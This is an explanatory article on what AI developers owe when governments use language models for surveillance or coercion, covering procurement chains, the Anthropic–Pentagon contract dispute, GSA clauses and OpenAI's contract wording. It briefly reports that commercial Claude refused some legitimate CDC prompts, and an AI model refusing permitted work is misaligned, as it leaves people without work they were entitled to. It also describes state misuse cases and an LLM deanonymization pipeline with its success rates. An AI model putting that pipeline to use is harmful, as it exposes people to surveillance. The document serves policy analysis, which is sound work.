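# What AI developers owe when governments use their models for surveillance or coercion

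## How governments obtain AI models and where misuse can occur

Governments buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for much the same office work as any large organisation, including drafting, translating, searching files and writing code. Some of these buyers also intercept phone calls, deport migrants and fight wars, and the same models can help with that work. People disagree about what developers, the companies that train the models, owe to those whom their customers watch or coerce. One answer is that a government alone should decide which uses are lawful. Other answers are that developers should set limits by contract, follow international human rights standards whatever national law permits, answer in court for knowing assistance, monitor what their customers do, or refuse such customers altogether. How much a developer could do under any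 of these answers depends on how the agency obtains its model.

Governments' trade with AI developers is recent. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court was ruling on a lawsuit that Anthropic brought after the Pentagon blacklisted it over the company's contract limits. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dropped its ban on military use in about early 2024, and Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons and surveillance a year later (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, 2025). In July 2025 the Pentagon took on Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). Anthropic's agreement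 was worth up to $200 million over two years. That December the department, by then calling itself the Department of War, announced GenAI.mil, a chatbot portal for more than 3 million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. The portal had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). At the end of August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini there (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

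### From the developer to the person affected

Suppose an interior ministry wants to transcribe and summarise the phone calls its police intercept. It buys access to a model from a cloud company that resells several developers' models, rather than directly from a developer. Its analysts then read a paragraph about each call instead of listening to it. Many agencies would also put an integrator, such as the contractor Palantir, between themselves and the cloud company to build the model into a finished product. The contracts, the logs (records of what users enter and what the model returns) and the power to switch the model off would then typically be held as follows.

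| Party | Contract | Logs | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | With the cloud company or integrator | Usually none | Can withhold new models; usually cannot reach a deployed one |
| Cloud company | With the developer and the buyer | Some traffic, for a limited time | Can suspend the account |
| Integrator, if any | With its suppliers and the agency | Depends on the product | Can remove or replace a model |
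| Agency | With the seller; accepts the developer's terms | Whatever its staff enter and receive | Can block or replace a model |
| Person affected | None | None | None |

The American military is the best-documented case, because both sides had to describe it in the lawsuit. Anthropic delivers its model to the department or to a main contractor. The California district court found that Anthropic cannot then read the prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. Unlike a maker of ordinary software, it also cannot push an update. To change the model's behaviour, it must train a new model, which cloud companies and the department test before they approve it. A developer in this position has nearly all of its influence before delivery.

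Commercial cloud services keep more records of use, but they mostly keep them to themselves. On Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) service for renting out models, developers cannot access the accounts where their models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS stores all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review whatever an automatic filter flags. For most OpenAI models, it stores only the flagged traffic. Some customers can obtain exemptions. AWS may suspend a customer that breaks the rules or ignores its questions, but it does not pass the stored material to the developers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

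The technology doesn't require that division. In June 2026, customers who wanted Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let Anthropic itself keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS now labels that arrangement "legacy". Governments can also be monitored less than other customers. In Azure Government, its separate cloud for US agencies, Microsoft leaves some abuse-monitoring features off and makes customers responsible for their own measures. A cloud company can still cut off services to a government customer if it decides to. In 2025, Microsoft disabled services to a unit of the Israeli military after an internal review found that its products were helping to carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians, according to AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*.

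An integrator puts more distance between the developer and the government customer, and makes the developer easier to replace. Palantir offers GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Meta's freely downloadable Llama through infrastructure it manages, according to its *AIP architecture*. The developers' staff have no access to prompts or outputs, and the developers retain nothing, according to Palantir's *AIP security and privacy*. The customer's administrator accepts each developer's terms and turns its models on or off, as Palantir's *Enable AIP features* explains. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved all its work on Maven, Palantir's military intelligence system, from Claude to rival models, an official told Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A developer that objects to a use may therefore lose the customer without stopping the use.

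Of everyone involved, agencies can cut off access to a model fastest. When President Trump ordered them to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, the leadership of the Department of Homeland Security had firewalls set up to block its staff from Claude, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The people agencies use these tools on have no comparable power. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for example, has used Mobile Fortify, an app that matches faces and fingerprints to agency records, since May 2025. The app does not depend on a language model, but it illustrates the problem. In January 2026, ICE had still not set up a process for the people it identifies to contest a result, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

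### Three kinds of state user

A government agency can contract directly with a developer, as the Pentagon did in July 2025. The developer then knows who the customer is and can negotiate the terms, even if it never sees how the agency uses the model.

A customer that gets a model through an integrator or reseller may never deal with the developer. ICE uses Palantir tools in which commercial language models sort the tips it receives. The models also translate the tips, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. The closest real parallel to the interior ministry is the Israeli military. Mednick and colleagues found from internal company documents and data that it bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and that its use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack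 of October 2023. OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with Israel's military. Both statements can be true, because a reseller's customer doesn't need a partnership with the model's developer.

People who work for a state can sign up for an AI model like any member of the public, without declaring their employer. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes several accounts that it banned, apparently linked to Chinese government entities. One user wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. Another wanted project plans for a "probe" to scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI could not confirm that any agency had built or used either tool, and it judged that individuals were using its models,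 rather than institutions adopting them. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports further requests for help in designing social media monitoring systems, from accounts that probably originated in China.

With an undeclared account, the developer has a direct contract with the user, holds the logs and can shut off access. Developers can therefore see most clearly what the smallest state users do, which is why the published cases of state abuse disproportionately involve lone officials with chatbot accounts. A ministry with a cloud contract would not leave such logs with the developer. A state can also do without outside developers' services. The Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (2025) revealed that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was building its own ChatGPT-like tool from intercepted Palestinian communications.

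### What language models add to surveillance

Police and spies tapped phones long before language models existed. They were limited largely by labour, since somebody had to listen, translate, compare files and write up the result.

Transcription and translation remove the first part of that labour. An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the military uses Azure to transcribe and translate calls, texts and voice messages gathered through mass surveillance. Analysts then search the text, for example for people giving each other directions, and check what they find against the military's own targeting systems. Both steps can introduce errors. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription model, can produce text that nobody spoke, including violent language. The military requires an Arabic speaker to check translations, but one officer had seen targeting errors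 caused by faulty machine translation into Hebrew. The ministry's summaries would make such errors harder to catch, because an analyst reading a paragraph sees even less of the original call.

Linking records means working out that two sets of data concern the same person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had published links to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed direct identifiers and gave a web-searching model a summary of what each user had written. The model correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per attempt. In a second experiment, a model extracted clues from the posts, a search found similar profiles, a model reasoned about the best candidates, and the system guessed only when its confidence score was high enough.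 With the threshold set so that 99% of guesses were right, this method found 45.1% of the matches, against 0.1% for an older technique without language models. The test subjects had not been hiding, so people who take care to stay anonymous should be harder to find. The researchers attribute the change to cost, since a skilled investigator could have used the same clues. At the first experiment's error rate, a police force that looked up 100,000 people and got 70,000 names back would have about 7,000 wrong ones.

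Models also write dossiers or assemble the material for them. ICE's ELITE, another Palantir product, uses generative AI to extract information from criminal records and warrants for deportation officers. FedScoop reported that Homeland Security exempted ELITE from the stricter checks that apply to "high-impact" AI because it produces only addresses and is not the principal basis for any decision. That distinction may make little difference to the people whose homes officers then visit.

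Lastly, models write software. eWeek's *OpenAI Finds Evidence AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT* describes a case from early 2025 in which users whom OpenAI later banned asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that they claimed sent Chinese security services real-time reports on protests in the West. The tool seemed to run on other models, including a version of Llama. Banning an account cuts off further help, but code the model has already helped write keeps working.

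### The developer's three tools

The California district court described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude, and any developer has roughly the same three. The first is training, which shapes what the model will do when asked. The second is a set of technical safeguards, software around the model that detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The third is the usage policy, a written list of forbidden uses that binds customers through their contract.

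Training and safeguards work on the text of a request, which seldom reveals who is asking or with what authority. A request to summarise a call reads the same whether the speaker is a kidnapper recorded under a judge's warrant or a journalist. AWS tells its public-sector customers that such mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need, for instance when police analysts review threatening messages. They can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to enable the model for the agency's work.

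Developers respond by loosening the first two tools for governments. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot intervene. Preventing misuse therefore depends mostly on the usage policy. For the Pentagon, the policy forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the court called it "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

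### Three senses of misuse

People who accuse a state of misusing AI may mean that it broke the law, broke the developer's usage policy, or violated someone's human rights. Any one of these can happen without the other two.

A purely legal breach can involve a routine use of AI. Federal rules required US agencies to stop, by April 2026, any high-impact use of AI that lacked certain minimum checks. In January, ICE was using OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés. ICE had classed this use as high-impact but had not finished the impact assessment or independent review. If ICE had continued past the deadline without finishing them, it would have broken a binding rule, even if OpenAI's policy allowed the use and every applicant was scored fairly.

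Some uses breach only a developer's policy. For example, one of the apparently state-linked users whom OpenAI banned in 2025 had asked ChatGPT to find and summarise each day's news relevant to China, including coverage of the Tiananmen anniversary. Reading published news is lawful and in itself harms nobody, although the summaries may have helped a censor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) nonetheless classes the accounts in this group as violating the company's policies on national security uses.

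Governments can violate human rights with the law's full support and without any developer's policy to prevent it. China's government is developing models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated purpose of monitoring and controlling what people communicate in those languages, as Ryan, Allen and colleagues found in *The party's AI* (2025). The state funds their development itself because most commercial models handle these languages too poorly for the task. Chinese law requires AI providers to detect and restrict content that "subverts state power". A milder version exists in the United States, where agencies buy from surveillance contractors information that they would need a warrant to collect themselves, as the journalist Jason Koebler argues in The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026).

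The interior ministry's transcription of calls could comply with or violate domestic law, the developer's usage policy and international human rights law. If parliament passes an emergency law letting the police intercept every call in a restive province, the transcription is lawful at home. Whether it breaks the usage policy depends on the wording, and a clause like the one in Anthropic's Pentagon policy, which protected Americans, would not cover the province. The people on the calls would still have a strong complaint under international human rights law, which forbids arbitrary interference with privacy.

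## The view that governments alone should decide lawful use

One view is that the law and the officials who apply it settle what a state may do with a model. If parliament has authorised the interior ministry to intercept every call in the province, for example, the developer's objections would not matter. A developer can stay out of government work altogether, but if it sells to an agency, it should accept a contract term that allows any lawful use and add no restrictions of its own.

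The US government has pressed this view hard. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 that Claude could join the GenAI.mil portal only if the company removed all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made that demand general policy on 9 January 2026, in a memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He told his acquisition chief to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. Hegseth also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

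His main reason was speed. He wanted soldiers to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and he judged that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. He did not define "lawful" or name anyone to settle doubtful cases, so the department's own lawyers would normally judge them first.

### The case for leaving it to officials

Supporters argue mainly from democratic accountability. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, backed the government in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, says decisions about war must stay with "constitutionally accountable officials" rather than chief executives. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law or withhold money, and judges can stop an illegal programme. The public has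 no such power over the head of an AI company, whose private judgement would override a public decision if he or she forbade something Congress had allowed. President Trump made the point more bluntly when he accused Anthropic of trying to make the department obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution.

One can accept this argument without trusting the current government. A company able to forbid mass surveillance could also forbid help to an ally, or drop its limits when it gets a new chief executive or new investors. Only a few developers make the most capable models, so a restriction they all adopted would work much like a law that nobody had voted for. Hegseth told Anthropic's executives in February 2026 that the department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it. O'Neill argues that a company that sells itself as indispensable to American power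 cannot fairly claim the right to decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself.

The other main argument is that a developer's objections could disrupt operations. Suppose analysts are using a model to search intercepted messages for a hostage's location. The contract forbids mass surveillance, and someone has to decide whether they may search a whole town's messages. If the model's maker can object halfway through, the commander has to keep a second tool ready or avoid using the first for anything important. This is why O'Neill holds that the government may treat "private veto claims" as a supply-chain concern once a company's product has become part of national security work. The federal appeals court in Washington gave this worry some weight in April 2026 when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, citing "an active military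 conflict".

### Civilian contracts

Civilian agencies came close to adopting the same rule. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates the contracts that many of them buy from, released a draft clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. *Basic Safeguarding* would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract, overriding any conflicting vendor terms. It would also have made contractors responsible for developers whose models they resold, so a developer could not have avoided the clause by selling through an integrator.

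Unlike Hegseth's memorandum, the draft covered technical safeguards as well as contracts. It would have barred AI systems from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". This would apparently have ruled out filters that blocked requests under the vendor's usage policy. GSA did not ask developers to retrain their models, however, so refusals that came from training could apparently have stayed.

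The same draft would have made misuse harder to discover. It would have let vendors' staff look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and barred vendors from using the data to inform their business decisions. Read literally, that bar would have stopped a developer that came across an abusive use in its logs from using those logs to decide whether to keep the customer.

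GSA dropped the broad licence after industry objected. A revised draft in June let agencies use a model only for the purposes and scope of work in their contract or order, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence.

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets it apply a new purchasing rule before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, before it took effect on 19 October, and they may add it to existing contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes since June, and a return of the "any lawful" licence is not among them. One change lets the government suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft had tied suspension to unresolved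 performance problems.

GSA kept the rule that its clause overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). If GSA also kept June's narrower licence, the clause's effect on a vendor's usage policy depends on what an agency orders. The clause would probably override a ban on surveillance if the agency ordered summaries of intercepted calls, but not if it ordered help with correspondence, which would not conflict with the ban.

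Some critics still see room for political pressure in another part of the clause, which requires vendors to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will (*‘Hallelujah’*, 2026) that an official could use this wording to try to "force the hand of a vendor", but he thought the final text was much less open to abuse than the drafts.

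By late 2026, "any lawful use" was Pentagon policy but apparently not a general condition of civilian purchases. GSA was expanding its business with Anthropic, whose limits the Pentagon had rejected. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that in October GSA offered agencies a 40% discount on Claude usage with no minimum purchase.

### Limits on a sale and control of an operation

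Anthropic declined to supply its model for two kinds of use, but it never claimed a right to run military operations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A company that limits how its product may be used does not take command of the military, which can turn to another supplier for the uses the company rules out.

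A condition that both sides know before delivery also does less damage than an objection raised during an operation, because commanders can plan around it. Anthropic could not have enforced an objection during an operation anyway, because it has no access to a model once the department is running it. The government's case against the company had relied on the claim that it kept backdoor access, but government lawyers later backed away from that claim.

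The operational argument is stronger where a supplier hosts the service. Microsoft did cut off services to an Israeli military unit, and a commander who depended on them would have had reason to worry. Even a fixed limit needs interpreting, as the hostage search illustrates. Officers unsure what counts as mass surveillance might hold back from a search that the contract allows. The developer's wording would then have affected an operation even though nobody had vetoed it. Precise definitions would reduce that problem but probably not eliminate it.

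A private veto is much less worrying because the government can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the department's right to pick its vendor as undisputed. In his memorandum, Hegseth also ordered programme managers to build AI systems from modular parts that they can replace quickly, which would reduce dependence on a single supplier.

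Moving Maven to rival models still took the Pentagon about half a year, a long wait for an army at war. The reply that the Pentagon can switch vendors also works only while some capable developer will sell without the disputed limit. If every leading developer refused the same use, the companies would together have decided what the armed forces could do with frontier AI, and supporters of the Pentagon's position could fairly call that a veto. Hegseth's remark about his other vendors suggests that the Pentagon was far from facing such a united refusal.

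### The trade associations' brief

Technology companies have their own reasons to resist a rule that only the government may set terms. TechNet and three other trade associations explain them in *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed on Anthropic's side in the Washington appeals court. They note that for over thirty years Congress has told agencies to buy commercially available technology as far as practicable, to save the government the time and expense of developing its own. Such purchases normally use the seller's commercial terms. Agencies add only the clauses that laws or executive orders require, or that fit standard commercial practice.

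The associations say the fight over Claude is a disagreement about those commercial terms, and that the Pentagon turned it into a national security finding. They argue that nothing in procurement law permits this, and that companies will reconsider selling to the government if an agency can exclude them for holding to their terms. That would also hurt the Pentagon, because Hegseth's strategy depends on getting the newest commercial models quickly.

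The associations' members have a financial interest, since many sell to the Pentagon and many use Claude in the products they sell. The associations' legal point still seems sound, but limited. A preference for commercial terms means that a supplier may ordinarily propose its own conditions and that an agency should not treat a proposal as sabotage, but the agency doesn't have to accept every condition. Commercial terms also cover many other matters, such as payment and liability, so their routine use in government contracts does not prove that limits on surveillance or weapons are routine.

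The Pentagon's conduct is better evidence that it can work with such limits. The two bans in Anthropic's usage policy applied to the department from the start. With them in place, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the July 2025 agreement. It did not identify any supply chain risk from Anthropic until March 2026.

### How much accountability there is

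The democratic argument works best when voters and judges can find out what officials are doing. Much military and intelligence work is secret, and people who don't know that an agency has searched their messages cannot easily sue or vote over it. Hegseth's memorandum also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Some of the rules that restrain officials are departmental policies of this kind, so the range of lawful uses could expand without a vote in Congress.

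The law may also be out of date. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI allows forms of surveillance of Americans that existing law "was not written to address". Supporters of government control can reply that Congress should change the law, and that a gap in a statute gives a company no authority to fill it. This is a serious reply, but it leaves people exposed until Congress acts. Surveillance is also unusual because it can weaken accountability. A government that can easily watch journalists, their sources and opposition campaigners is harder to vote out, so there is less reason to defer to its officials on the grounds that they answer to voters.

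This kind of accountability protects people outside the country even less. The Pentagon answers to American voters, and foreigners whose messages it analyses cannot vote in American elections. Anthropic's surveillance limit did not help them because it covered only Americans, who already had the most ways to hold the Pentagon to account.

### Governments without free elections or independent courts

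Hegseth wrote about the American armed forces, and O'Neill about the United States government. Neither takes a position on sales to governments that rig elections or control their judges. Their central argument does not apply to such governments, because it depends on someone being able to remove or overrule officials. Where a ruler writes the laws and appoints compliant judges, "any lawful use" means any use the ruler wants. Chinese law requires AI providers to carry out political censorship, so a developer that promised a Chinese agency any lawful use would be agreeing to help with that censorship.

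The operational argument also applies to secret police, who need tools that won't fail in the middle of a raid. That need explains why they would want an unrestricted contract, but it gives a developer no reason to grant one unless the police have a right to carry out the raid.

Supporters of this view could keep their principle by letting the developer's home government decide which foreign states may buy its models. For an American company, the U.S. government would do this through export controls. Elected officials would still make the decision, but they would answer to American voters and not to the people under surveillance. The company would still have to decide for itself about any sale the controls didn't cover.

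Many government customers fall between an open democracy and a dictatorship. Israel has competitive elections and working courts, but its military has collected in bulk the calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, who cannot vote in those elections. In the interior ministry's country, people in the province may be able to vote but be too few to change the government, and the emergency law may keep their complaints out of court. A developer that wanted to defer only to accountable governments would have to decide whether these qualify, which is the kind of political judgement that supporters of this view don't want companies to make.

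## The view that developers should set limits by contract

Supporters of contract limits accept that companies will sometimes make political judgements about their customers, but they want companies to make those judgements before the sale and write them down as a short list of uses the customer agrees to give up. A customer that dislikes the list can buy elsewhere. Anthropic took this position with the Pentagon, and OpenAI says it secured similar limits in a contract it signed the day after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. The protection such a list offers depends on its wording, and the clauses OpenAI has published leave the government a lot of discretion.

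### The case for developer limits

A developer usually knows more than its customers about where its model fails. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that language models draw their answers from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a correct answer once and a wrong one the next time. Anthropic had not trained or tested Claude to run weapons without human oversight. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that today's models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets on their own, and that selling them for that purpose would endanger soldiers and civilians.

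On surveillance, he mostly argues that the law is out of date. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but AI can automatically combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and do this for huge numbers of people. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), supported Anthropic in court partly because of how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect.

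Better models will weaken the case against autonomous weapons but worsen the surveillance problem, because they make dossiers cheaper to compile and more complete. Amodei accepts that autonomous weapons may one day be vital to national defence, and he offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. Anthropic's one technical reason for the surveillance limit was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But the limit rests mainly on a view of what a democratic government should be able to do, on which an AI company has no special expertise.

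Some critics of military AI also distrust developers' judgement. In The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the Pentagon's reliance on companies to forecast the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She wants independent assessments instead. Her objection is a good reason not to treat a developer's assurance that a model is safe as conclusive, but a weaker reason to make a developer sell a model for a use it considers unsafe.

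### What Anthropic loosened and what it kept

Anthropic's ordinary usage policy forbids surveillance of people without their consent, which would rule out much of what an intelligence agency does. In 2024 the company made exceptions for selected agencies. According to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, they could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence campaigns or warn of possible military action. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* lets the company tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities".

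The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026, the policy for the Pentagon's suppliers had expanded its exceptions to include offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic also made Claude Gov refuse fewer requests involving classified documents, military operations or threat analysis.

Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, but it is unclear how precisely its Pentagon contract defined them. In March 2026, the blogger thezvi pointed out in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that none of the contract's language was public and that "domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard term in American law. Anthropic's limits may therefore have had some of the gaps that critics later found in OpenAI's.

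### The negotiation

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions when the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025. They argued over the last two restrictions from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, mainly in emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that in early December Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States that Claude could help stop, and that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. Michael later told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. He described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".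 The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy.

Anthropic's offer to relax a rule in an emergency seems to have hurt the company. Michael took it to mean that generals would have to phone a contractor for permission. A ban without exceptions would have avoided the phone call, but nobody could have relaxed it in an emergency.

In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also rejected any distinction between offensive and defensive weapons.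 Amodei objected that "all lawful uses" would not solve the surveillance problem, because US law permits some domestic surveillance.

The two sides may have come close to a deal. thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, describes two late disagreements, one of them over the phrase "as appropriate". The department wanted to use it to qualify its promise of human oversight and the ability to override or disable the system. Anthropic's lawyers feared that officials could decide that no override was appropriate. The department was willing to drop most uses of the phrase.

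The other disagreement was about bulk data. Anthropic offered to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on spying for foreign intelligence, as long as Claude did not have to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans, but the department insisted on that analysis. According to Pirate Wires, Michael considered both of Anthropic's concerns "red herrings". If thezvi's sources are right, the surveillance limit was the main issue still in dispute.

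On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that their concerns were "understandable", but he gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would blacklist the company, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the department's latest draft had made "virtually no progress" on either limit. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, but he and Michael kept negotiating. On 4 March, after seeing Anthropic's latest draft, Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

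### OpenAI's text of 28 February

On 27 February, OpenAI signed its own agreement for use on classified networks. The next day it published some of the clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The published clauses are narrower than these red lines.

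The agreement begins by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. This is essentially the standard Anthropic had rejected, so any further limit has to come from a later sentence.

The weapons clause forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Where no rule requires human control, the clause forbids nothing. It also cites a Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons, but a weapon can pass its tests and still fire without a person's approval. Likewise, the clause on other high-stakes decisions covers only decisions that already need a human's approval.

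The first surveillance sentence requires the department to follow rules that already bound it, including the Fourth Amendment and FISA, when it handles private information for intelligence purposes. The next sentence bans "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". If an agency used the model to search millions of Americans' messages, but required a supervisor's approval for each search and deleted the results after a year, it could argue that these rules were constraints and that its monitoring was therefore allowed.

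The term "private information" left another gap. The first text would have left the location records, browsing histories and financial details that data brokers sell "up for grabs", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. A final clause allows domestic law enforcement only where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, and other laws permit it.

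These clauses mostly repeat rules that already bound the department. They may still help OpenAI, which says it could end the contract if the government broke its terms. An agency that used the model to break surveillance law would then risk losing access to the model as well as court action.

### The addition of 2 March

After many people criticised the deal, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went back to Michael to strengthen it. He admitted to employees that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed and that the announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The two new sentences had not yet been formally signed when Axios reported them. In September, OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement bans using its technology for mass domestic surveillance.

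The first new sentence forbids the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". This is an improvement because it drops the word "unconstrained" and doesn't require surveillance to be "mass", so it appears to protect even a single American whom an agency targets.

The word "intentionally" weakens that limit. Agencies that target foreigners also collect the communications of Americans who talk to them, which they call incidental collection and consider lawful. The government could say that it never intended to watch those Americans. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, a former Pentagon official who worked on military AI called the word a "get out of jail free card". The article also cites a 2013 Senate hearing at which James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, denied that the National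 Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans and added, "Not wittingly". Documents leaked by Edward Snowden soon showed that the NSA routinely did.

The loophole may be smaller than the critics suggest. The clause is about how the department uses the AI system, not how it obtained the data. An analyst who asks the model what a particular American said in a set of calls is using the model intentionally, even if the agency collected those calls incidentally.

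The sentence also begins "Consistent with applicable laws". The government could read this to mean that the clause bans only surveillance that is already illegal. OpenAI could reply that the ban can cover lawful surveillance too, and that the laws are mentioned to help interpret it. The permission for "all lawful purposes" supports the government's reading. The second new sentence supports OpenAI's, because it restricts the use of purchased data, which the law largely lets agencies buy and analyse.

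In that second sentence, the department "understands" the limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, considers this an improvement on current law if the department applies it in good faith. But he also imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might get around it, in comments that thezvi reproduces:

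- FISA defines surveillance roughly as intercepting the contents of communications. Since the contract cites FISA, the lawyer would argue that analysing purchased location data isn't surveillance at all.
- Tracking and monitoring imply watching somebody over time. A single search for everyone who went to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York would be neither.
- "The Department understands" might be weaker than a plain statement that the contract prohibits something.

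Carson co-founded a political group that receives some of its funding from Anthropic, but his argument can be judged on its merits. The first point looks weak to me, because it would make the words about commercially acquired data almost meaningless, and lawyers generally avoid reading a contract that way. The second is harder to answer, because the clause doesn't mention single searches, and an agency that ran thousands of them could learn much of what continuous monitoring would reveal.

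### Intelligence agencies and later changes in the law

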